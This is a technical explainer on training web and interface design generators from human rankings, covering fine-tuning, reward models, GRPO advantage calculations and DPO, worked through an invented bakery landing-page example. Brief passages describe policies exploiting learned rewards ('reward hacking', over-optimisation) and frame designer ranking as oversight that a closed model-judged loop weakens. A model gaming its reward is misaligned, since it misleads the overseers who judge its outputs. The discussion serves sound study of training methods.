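# Training Design Generators on Human Rankings: From Supervised Fine-Tuning to a Learned Reward

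## How a design generator is trained, from examples to rankings

A design generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written request into a visual design, such as a web page, an app screen or an illustration. Many are large language models that write the design as code, using HTML for the structure of a page, JavaScript for its behaviour and SVG for drawings built from lines and shapes. A browser turns the code into a picture, and people judge the picture. This matters for training because the picture can be ruined by a tiny change in the code or look the same after a large rewrite.

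Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from rewards for its own behaviour. In this setting, the generating model being trained is called the policy, and one full output it produces for a prompt is called a completion.

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Apple with 21 professional designers. The team asked an open code model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, for a well-designed web page in HTML. A text-to-image model generated any images the page needed from short descriptions in the code. A headless browser, which runs without a visible window, then took a screenshot of the page. The designers worked from the screenshot and the written description.

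An invented case will make the stages of training concrete. The prompt is "a landing page for a neighbourhood bakery that takes orders online", and the policy returns four completions:

- Page A is tidy but generic, with every element the same size.
- Page B opens with a large photograph of bread, a short headline and an obvious order button.
- Page C sets pale grey text over a photograph, so that visitors can hardly read it.
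- Page D looks as good as B, but its order button sits at the very bottom of a long page.

All four pages render without errors. A designer looks at them and orders them B, D, A, C.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Before anyone ranks anything, the policy has to produce pages worth ranking. Developers get there with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to reproduce chosen example outputs. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WebVibe*, train a website generator with the standard loss, which for one example page comes to:

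$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\big), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example page, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are its tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. The policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability $p_t$ to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all the examples. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on training with human feedback, notes that this is the same loss as in pretraining on web text, except that developers mask out the prompt, so the policy learns to write only the page.

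This stage doesn't require anyone to look at the policy's own outputs. People can choose the training examples beforehand, but programs and other models often choose them in recent work on web pages. Jiang and colleagues trained on 31,542 synthetic websites, accepting a site only after a headless browser had clicked through its planned links and widgets and confirmed that they worked. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, had two models each write a page for the same instruction, then used GPT-5 to score screenshots of both and kept the page with the higher score.

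SFT is good at teaching the policy to write a complete page in the right format, with the right libraries, and to stop when the page is finished. It can do this with little data. *WebGen-R1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter code model on 600 pages written by GPT-4.1 raised its score on AAS, one of the paper's quality metrics, by 18.68%, with large gains in structural correctness. But Jiang and colleagues note that SFT trains the policy to imitate tokens without checking whether the resulting links and widgets work, and that a policy trained this way can fall into repetitive loops.

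It also does not teach which of two valid pages is better. If the training example for the bakery prompt is page B, a policy that favours page D is penalised wherever D's code differs from B's. A policy that favours B would be penalised in the same way if the example were D, because the formula does not account for which page is the better design. The formula also does not weight tokens by their effect on the picture. Changing a single colour token could make page B's text illegible, like page C's, and the loss on that token need be no larger than the loss for choosing a different but equally good word in the headline.

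There is some direct evidence, from text rather than pages, that human ratings can improve while this loss gets worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that their models began to overfit after one pass over the data, as measured by the loss on held-out examples. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because further training kept improving people's ratings. They picked the final SFT model using a learned score of human preference instead of the loss.

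Careful selection of examples does bring some taste into SFT. When Xiao and colleagues keep the better of two pages, the policy learns to imitate winners. But it is never trained on the losers, so it gets no information about what to avoid, which training on comparisons provides. Wu and colleagues give two further reasons for collecting comparisons from designers instead of examples: designers tend not to write the code that an example would require, and one prompt may have many good answers.

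### Sampling and ranking

A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can yield many different pages. A setting called temperature controls how varied they are. The completions for one prompt form a group, such as pages A to D.

People do not necessarily see the whole group. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 pages for each description, scored them with UIClip, a model that rates interface screenshots, and showed designers only the top eight. They did this so that designers would not spend time on obviously bad screens, which seems sensible. But it means that a model limits the designers' choices at a stage that looks entirely human. If UIClip gave an unusual but excellent layout a low score, designers would not get to rank it.

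The ranking orders the group from best to worst, and a group of $K$ completions yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. The bakery ranking contains six: B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C, and A over C. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses at a time to speed up collection, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. The ranking doesn't record how much better one completion is than another. The designer may have found B and D nearly equal and C hopeless, but "B, D, A, C" doesn't show this.

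Researchers use these comparisons to evaluate design generators as well as to train them. In *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that work in the design program Figma, professional designers compare outputs without knowing which model made them. Design Arena, a public voting site, turns its users' pairwise choices into chess-style Elo ratings. Such votes affect the policy only when a developer uses them to train it.

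### From a ranking to a changed policy

The simplest use of a ranking doesn't change the policy. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples $N$ completions and keeps the one that scores highest. With $N=4$ and the designer as scorer, the bakery gets page B, and the same model handles the next customer's prompt. If the developer collects the winners and runs supervised fine-tuning on them, the method becomes rejection sampling, which changes the policy but still trains it only on winners.

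Reinforcement learning also uses the lower-ranked completions. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used in much of the recent work on web pages, gives each completion an advantage, a signed number that depends on how it compares with the rest of its group. The update makes B more probable and C less so. The designer provides only the ranking and does not write any code or explain the choice.

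Pushing on any signal hard enough can damage what the policy already does well, so many developers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference version of itself, usually the model as SFT left it. With $r(x,y)$ as the reward for page $y$, training then maximises

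$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

For a single sampled page, the KL penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. If the policy is eight times as likely as the reference to produce page B, the penalty is about $2.1\beta$, and B needs at least that much extra reward to justify the shift. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase reward. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token to limit over-optimisation, in which a learned score keeps rising while human judgement of the outputs falls. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), however, describes web generators trained with GRPO and no explicit KL penalty.

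Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, pursues the same trade-off with less machinery. It takes pairs in which a person chose page $y^+$ over page $y^-$ and lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

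where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the pair B and C, the loss falls as the policy raises B, relative to the reference, by more than it raises C. DPO needs no separate model to hand out scores and no fresh sampling during the update. The price is that the policy learns from pages somebody has already compared, which may look less and less like the pages it currently writes.

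### The reward model and the closed loop

Reinforcement learning uses far more completions than people can review, so developers train a reward model on human rankings to give any completion a score. For each of the six pairs, training pushes the score of the higher-ranked completion above the score of the other, such as B above D. The reward model can then score bakery or florist pages that no person has seen.

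In the InstructGPT project, contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and those rankings trained the reward model. The reinforcement-learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the outputs in this stage, so human judgement affected it only through the rankings the reward model had been trained on.

Once a model scores each new batch, training can run in a loop without human scoring. The policy writes pages, a browser renders them, the model scores them, and an update adjusts the policy before the next batch. The scorer can be a reward model or a model judge, which is a general-purpose model prompted to score or compare completions without being trained on the project's own rankings. Xiao and colleagues used a model judge on 20,000 prompts, with no human scoring inside the loop. A rule-based checker tested the HTML, GPT-5 graded a screenshot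 of each page, and a web agent clicked through the page to see whether it responded.

Jiang and colleagues closed their loop with a reward that combines software tests and a model's judgment. A page that fails to render earns nothing. For any other page, half the reward is the share of link and widget tests it passes, and the other half is its visual similarity to reference screenshots, as judged by a fixed model. The judge doesn't have to assess taste, because it measures resemblance to a known target. The bakery prompt has no such target, so in a closed loop the scorer has to decide whether B is better than D.

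### Where the recipe comes from

The method began outside design. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. They trained a reward model on the answers while training the policy against it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to instruction-following and established the three-stage recipe of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. People preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as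 many parameters.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how the recipe gained many more parts by 2026. Open recipes of 2024 typically ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In 2025 DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central. Several recipes of 2026 train a set of specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merge them through on-policy distillation. A single student model writes its own completions and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, instead describes successive rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic work and general ability, with distillation between stages to preserve earlier skills.

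*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes five specialists, one of which generates landing pages, presentations and data visualisations. Its developers rewrote designers' prompts into the language of ordinary users and had a panel of designers evaluate the results. Merging the specialists into one student adds a step between the designers and the final model. The student learns to match the web specialist's probabilities and so picks up whatever taste the specialist has acquired, but no designer ranks the student's own pages unless the developers arrange it.

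### Ranking as oversight

Christiano and colleagues called the person who compares the clips a "human overseer", which is also a fairly good term for a designer ranking landing pages. When the designer ranks D below B because D's order button is buried, the designer decides that the policy will get less reward for burying the button. In the pipeline from SFT to closed loop, the ranking is the step where a person controls what training rewards. So whether to close the loop is a question about oversight as well as about saving the designer's time.

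A reward model preserves that control imperfectly. The data contain the designer's ranking but not the reason for preferring B. B and D differ in the position of the button, but also in length, photograph and headline, so a reward model could fit "B over D" by scoring short pages higher. More rankings would help separate these explanations if they covered the kinds of pages the policy later writes, but they may not. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from SFT models, and only some came from models already in reinforcement learning. As the policy changed, the reward model therefore had to score outputs that were less like most of those it had been trained on.

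One remedy from the early work is to keep collecting human judgments during training. Christiano and colleagues showed people new clips throughout training and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the last two stages, using new comparisons of outputs from the current best policy. Both options require more of the human labeling that the reward model was meant to reduce.

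With a model judge, control shifts to whoever writes the judge's instructions, and the judge has biases that nobody on the project chose. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) notes that model judges and learned reward models for interfaces can favor a particular presentation order, longer answers or their own outputs. Such a bias distorts the result of a one-off evaluation, but in a closed loop it also becomes part of the reward, so the policy will drift towards longer pages if they score higher. A designer panel that inspects the finished model can still refuse to release it, but this is much coarser control than choosing the winning page in each group.

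## Turning a ranking of several outputs into a training update

A designer's ranking of B, D, A, C gives the order of the pages, but a training update needs a number for each page. GRPO computes these numbers, which are called advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and the steps are the same for web pages.

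Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a modification of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward that a partly written completion will earn. A completion counts as good if its reward is higher than the prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. GRPO drops the value model and compares each completion's reward with the average for a group of completions sampled from the same prompt.

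GRPO can also work without a reward model when a program can check the answers. Some explainers, such as nilenso's *Reinforcement Learning with GRPO*, describe it as working without one, but Shao and colleagues trained a reward model for their original experiments. They remark that comparing completions within a group suits reward models well, because those models also learn from comparisons.

### One GRPO step

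For a prompt $x$, the policy writes $G$ completions, $y_1, \dots, y_G$. A scorer gives each one a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean makes better-than-average completions positive and the rest negative. The standard deviation (std) measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean, and dividing by it puts every group on the same scale. Training then adjusts the policy to increase

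$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts and the groups sampled for them. Completion $i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy of the policy that generated the group. The two policies are identical before the first update, so every ratio starts at 1. Training increases $J$ by raising the ratio for tokens in pages with positive advantages and lowering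 it for tokens in pages with negative ones.

Every token in a page gets the same advantage. If page D's advantage is positive, the update reinforces the tokens that make its order button hard to find along with those that make the rest of the page attractive. Only comparisons with many other pages can separate the harmful tokens from the helpful ones.

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in page B had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated the page. Once updates raise that probability above 0.36, the token stops contributing to the reward part of the gradient. Page C has a negative advantage, so a token there that also started at 0.30 stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.24. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped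 term, so training can still correct it. For example, if the probability of B's token has fallen to 0.20, training still pushes it back up.

According to the RLHF Book, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch before sampling again. Shao and colleagues took only one, so all the ratios were still 1 and clipping changed nothing. The reward part of the update is then the SFT gradient for each page, averaged over the page's tokens and multiplied by the page's advantage, which is negative for a page like C.

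The last term is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$. Shao and colleagues estimate it for each token as

$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})},$$

which is zero when the policy and the reference agree and positive otherwise. For a token that the policy has made twice as likely as the reference does, $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.19. With their $\beta$ of 0.04, the charge is less than 0.01, which is small beside an advantage of around 1. InstructGPT's training subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO subtracts it from the objective instead, so the advantages depend only on how the completions compare.

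With 64 completions per question, this procedure raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Some later recipes for mathematics, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), leave out the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Leaving it out is riskier in design, where a learned taste score may be inaccurate for unfamiliar pages.

Because of the factor $1/|y_i|$, padding a bad page reduces the penalty on each of its tokens. This matters for web pages, which can run to thousands of tokens. If two losing pages both have an advantage of -1.16, but one has 2,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token of the longer page gets half the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this length bias and proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which divides by a constant instead of by $|y_i|$.

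### From places to advantages

The simplest way to put a ranking into the formula is to use each page's number of wins as its reward. Page B beats three pages, D beats two, A beats one and C beats none, so the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.29, which gives B an advantage of $1.5/1.29 = 1.16$.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, skip the standardising and assign evenly spaced advantages from 2 for the best completion to -2 for the worst. A completion in place $k$ gets

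$$A = 2 - \frac{4(k-1)}{G-1}.$$

| Page | Place | Wins | Standardised wins | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.16 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| A | 3 | 1 | -0.39 | -0.67 |
| C | 4 | 0 | -1.16 | -2 |

The last two columns differ only by a constant factor of 1.72. For a complete ranking made by a person, switching from standardised wins to even spacing therefore has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1.72 and dividing $\beta$ by 1.72. The methods differ by more than a constant factor only when the input is a set of scores, because standardising keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores and ranking discards them.

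(The figure of 1.29 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ gives 1.12, and the standardised advantages become 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34. Both conventions are common.)

The ranking need not come from a person. Cumulus' *SFT and Online RL for Visual Generation* describes a design pipeline in which an external judge ranks several completions for each prompt. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train an image generator with a model that compares every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is its win rate. For four images ranked in a consistent order, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Standardising these rates gives the same advantages as standardising the number of wins.

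A model's pairwise judgments can also contradict one another. It might prefer B to D, D to A, A to B, and all three to C. A, B and D then have two wins each and C has none, so the advantages are 0.5 for each of those three and -1.5 for C. Treating the three pages in the cycle as tied seems right. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages a preference score over the other members of the group instead of counting wins, so in principle a narrow win can count for less than a clear one.

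### When one score is far from the rest

Choi and colleagues illustrate the case for ranks with five invented rewards, one of them an outlier:

| Reward | Standardised | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 0.1 | -0.20 | 1 |
| 0.0 | -0.26 | 0 |
| -0.1 | -0.33 | -1 |
| -1.0 | -0.92 | -2 |

The outlier raises the mean to 0.4, so the second-best completion falls below average and GRPO makes it less likely. The outlier also increases the standard deviation, so the advantages of the three middle completions span only 0.13. If the top reward had been 0.2 instead of 3.0, the second-best completion would have had an advantage of 0.54 rather than -0.20, with the same reward and rank.

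This is a fault only if the 3.0 is inaccurate. If one bakery page really is far better than the other four, the policy should move towards it, and the small differences among the others hardly matter. But if the reward model overrates, say, large photographs, the same calculation gives most of the positive update to a page that was scored too high. Choi and colleagues assume that such errors are common. Reward models are trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer, so the order of their scores should be more reliable than the distances between them.

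*HumorGen* (2026), a project on joke writing, makes the opposing argument. It first standardised raw Elo ratings, because the gaps between ratings reflect how strongly judges preferred one joke to another, and ranks discard that information. But the ratings were heavily skewed, so it also tested evenly spaced ranks from 1 to -1, which put the median advantage at exactly zero.

Ranks limit how much a single score can distort the update. In a group of $G$ completions, a standardised advantage can reach $\sqrt{G-1}$ (with the standard deviation that divides by $G$), which is 7.9 for 64 completions, while an evenly spaced advantage never exceeds 2.

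### The price of even spacing

Choi and colleagues also calculate how their advantages affect the randomness of an update. The policy's gradient for one prompt is roughly

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i X_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the direction in parameter space that makes completion $i$ more likely. Suppose the random parts of the $X_i$ are uncorrelated and all have the same expected squared size, $v$. The expected squared noise in the gradient is then $v/G$ times the average of $A_i^2$.

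For standardised rewards that average is always 1, using the standard deviation that divides by $G$. For evenly spaced ranks from 2 to -2 it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}.$$

With four completions this comes to 2.22, which matches the average for the bakery pages, $(4 + 0.44 + 0.44 + 4)/4 = 2.22$. With eight it is 1.71, and it approaches 1.33 as groups grow. If GRPO's standard deviation is computed by dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$, the increase over GRPO rises to 2.96 times for four completions and 1.96 times for eight.

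The increase comes from the endpoints, not from using ranks. *HumorGen* also uses ranks, but its advantages are exactly half as large, so their average square is 0.56 for four completions, well below GRPO's value of 1. Larger advantages increase both the useful part of the update and the noise.

The larger steps complicate the comparison between the methods. Choi and colleagues report that their policy matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, but it also moved away from its starting point about twice as fast. On a summarisation task, their 8-billion-parameter model had drifted as far from the reference after 100 steps as the GRPO version had after 200. Some of the speedup may therefore come from taking larger steps. Running GRPO with its advantages scaled up by a matching constant would help settle this.

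### Small gaps, bad groups and separate prompts

Standardising makes a group's advantages independent of how far apart its scores are. Suppose a reward model scores four pages for one prompt at 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and four pages for another at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The gaps in the second group are 20 times as large, but so is the standard deviation, so both groups get the advantages -1.16, -0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the advantages.

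This becomes a problem when the scores are noisy. If each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, two neighbouring pages in the tight group will swap places about one time in four. In the other group they will practically never swap. Yet both groups have an equally strong effect on the policy. Wang and colleagues call the inflated numbers an "illusory advantage". They show that the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and they attribute much of the reward hacking in image training to this effect. The extreme case is a group of two, where *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that only the order of the two rewards matters.

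Converting the closely spaced scores to ranks does not help, because scores spread from 0.80 to 0.83 get the same ranks as scores spread from 0.2 to 0.8. Choi and colleagues count this as an advantage because it amplifies small but reliable differences, but it also amplifies noise when the order is nearly random. Wang and colleagues take a better approach and get the order from direct comparisons of image pairs. They argue that when two images are close in quality, judging which is better is more reliable than scoring each one accurately.

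A strict ranking also has a winner even when every output is bad. If four bakery pages all set pale grey text over a photograph, like page C, the most legible one still gets an advantage of 1.16, and the update makes it more likely. If all four pages are excellent, the lowest-ranked page gets -1.16 even though it is only slightly worse than the others.

This problem matters less over many groups. If the policy sometimes produces a legible page, that page will rank highest whenever it appears, and legible pages will become more common. But a ranking can't favour a kind of page that never appears in a group, which is one reason SFT has to come first.

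Finally, ranks can't be compared across prompts. The best of four bakery pages and the best of four tax dashboards both score 3, even if the bakery page is ready to publish and the dashboard is unusable. The developer therefore can't use these rewards to find out which prompts the policy handles badly. Nor do the rewards show progress, because the average number of wins in a group of four is 1.5 both before and after training. Measuring improvement requires an outside comparison, such as new pages against pages from an earlier version of the policy.

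### Competition within the group

Rank rewards also break an assumption behind GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean normally reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update, but the proof assumes that each completion's reward depends only on that completion. A rank depends on the whole group, since adding a better page lowers page D's rank.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyze GRPO when each completion's reward depends on the others in its group. They use the version that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The average update then contains an extra term that gives each completion credit for lowering the rewards of the others, with weight $1/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size.

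This is harmless for plain win rates. The win rates in a group always add up to the same total, so lowering the other pages' rewards is the same as raising a page's own. The extra term only multiplies the update by $G/(G-1)$, which makes it a third larger for groups of four.

Small groups weaken a bonus for variety, which a developer might add if every bakery page opens with the same photograph of bread. In a group of two, both pages earn the same bonus for differing from each other, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO keeps none of the bonus's intended weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

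They tested this on open-ended text prompts, with a reward that multiplied an answer's quality by a factor that grew with its distance from the rest of the group. With groups of two, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while raising the quality score of a single answer from 7.58 to 9.04. A corrected version, which credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's average reward, ended with 4.56 distinct answers and a single-answer quality of 8.51. All of these answers were text rather than designs, and models scored them. But the cancellation comes from the arithmetic, so it would affect web pages in the same way.

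### Broken pages, ties and the division by spread

Developers can handle the worst pages with a penalty for broken output. In Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv*, for example, a small part of the reward depends on whether a sketch compiles and paints something. If page C fails to render and loses 3 points, the bakery rewards become 3, 2, 1 and -3, and the advantages become 0.86 for B, 0.48 for D, 0.10 for A and -1.43 for C. Page A's advantage has gone from slightly negative to slightly positive, even though A is still in third place, because the update now mainly makes pages like C less likely.

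The penalty has no effect if every page in the group is broken. Taking 3 points from all four pages also lowers the mean by 3, so the advantages don't change. To make a whole group of bad pages less likely, the developer has to apply the penalty after subtracting the mean, or compare the rewards with a standard from outside the group.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) takes something like the second approach. It divides the training data by preference group, meaning people with similar tastes, and standardises each reward against that group's past rewards, so four bad pages could all get negative advantages. But this requires scores that are comparable across batches, which ranks are not.

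Allowing ties means designers don't have to invent a difference between pages. If the designer can't choose between B and D, the two pages split the wins for first and second place equally, and the rewards are 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 0. B and D then both get an advantage of 0.82, A gets -0.41 and C gets -1.22. A designer who finds all four pages equally bad can tie them all, so that none is treated as the winner.

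In a complete tie, the standard deviation is zero and, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes, the advantage is undefined. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage in a tied group is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* filters out groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. Either way, the designer has spent time ranking a group that contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

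A more direct fix for small gaps is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The scores from 0.80 to 0.83 then give a top advantage of 0.015, and the scores from 0.2 to 0.8 give 0.3, so the wider group has 20 times the weight in the update. For strict human rankings of four outputs, this only changes the step size, because the scores are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.29.

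The division matters more when the designer only accepts or rejects each page. If one page out of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.88 without it. If four pass, each has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that the division gives too much influence to prompts where nearly all pages pass or nearly all fail. The paper on personalised optimisation seems to find the opposite, that groups with moderate pass rates dominate the update.

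Adding up the sizes of the advantages reconciles the two. The total for the group with one pass is 66% of the total for the evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. So the division gives lopsided groups more influence than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for large groups in which a share $p$ of the completions passes, the size of the update scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it.

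The RLHF Book warns that no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has a drawback, because a prompt on which only one completion succeeds may be where the policy has most to learn. Experiments suggest the right choice depends on the scorer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the rewards came from a model trained on preferences, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of training for reasoning, found that removing it helped when rewards were tightly clustered and changed little when they were spread out. Learned scores of taste are noisy, and pages written by one policy for one prompt may well get similar scores, so a design project that trains on them probably has good reason to leave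 the division out.

### How many rankings a run needs

GRPO doesn't require the scorer to be a model. A designer could rank every group as it appears, so that the reward comes directly from human judgement, but the number of groups makes this difficult.

Choi and colleagues trained their largest model on the summarisation task for 200 steps, sampling eight completions for each of 128 prompts at every step. A reward model scored the completions. If people had ranked them instead, they would have had to produce 25,600 rankings of eight, which would take about 427 hours at one minute each. A minute is a low estimate for ranking web pages, since it leaves seven and a half seconds to look at each one. Even at that rate, if the 21 designers in the Apple study had shared the work, each would have spent about 20 hours on it, and training would have paused for six minutes at every step.

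Larger groups would be worse. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 completions for each question, which gives 2,016 pairs, and a person probably couldn't rank 64 bakery pages reliably.

A developer can cut the labour by using one group per step for 110 steps, which needs only 110 rankings, or less than two hours of work. But that is fewer rankings than Choi and colleagues' setup uses in a single step. The random error in an update shrinks with the square root of the number of independent groups averaged, so an update based on one group typically has about 11 times the random error of one based on 128. A run this small might teach a narrow preference, such as keeping the order button near the top of the page, but it is unlikely to teach much about design in general.

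Each ranking is also useful only briefly, because GRPO discards the group and samples a new one once a few gradient steps have changed the policy. If the developer restarts the run with a different learning rate, the designers have to start ranking again. With a reward model, the same set of rankings can be used for the rest of the run and for later runs.

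## Fitting a reward model to rankings

Designers rank pages, but a reward model has to give each page a numerical score, $r(x,y)$, so the developer first needs a rule that relates these scores to the designers' choices.

### From a gap in scores to a probability

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers page B to page D depends only on the gap between their scores:

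$$P(B \succ D \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,D)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,D))}}$$

If B and D have equal scores, the predicted chance that a designer prefers B is 50%. It rises to 82% if B scores 1.5 more than D, and to 95% if B scores 3 more.

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the designer's actual choice. If the model scores B 1.5 higher than D, the loss is 0.20 when the designer prefers B and 1.70 when the designer prefers D. The slope of the loss is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so an unexpected choice changes the scores about 4.5 times as much as an expected one.

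Bradley-Terry ratings are familiar from games, where each player meets many opponents, but page B is compared with only three other pages, once each. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why a model for repeated matches should work on comparisons this sparse. It probably works partly because a reward model computes each score from the contents of the prompt and the page, instead of storing a separate rating for each page. Evidence for legible headlines can therefore build up over thousands of pages that each appear in only one group. The model predicts a new page's score from its resemblance to pages that people have ranked.

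### Using the whole order

The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to a complete ranking. It treats the designer as picking the best page in the group, then the best of the remaining pages, and so on. The probability of the bakery ranking is

$$P(B \succ D \succ A \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_D}+e^{r_A}+e^{r_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_D}}{e^{r_D}+e^{r_A}+e^{r_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_C}}.$$

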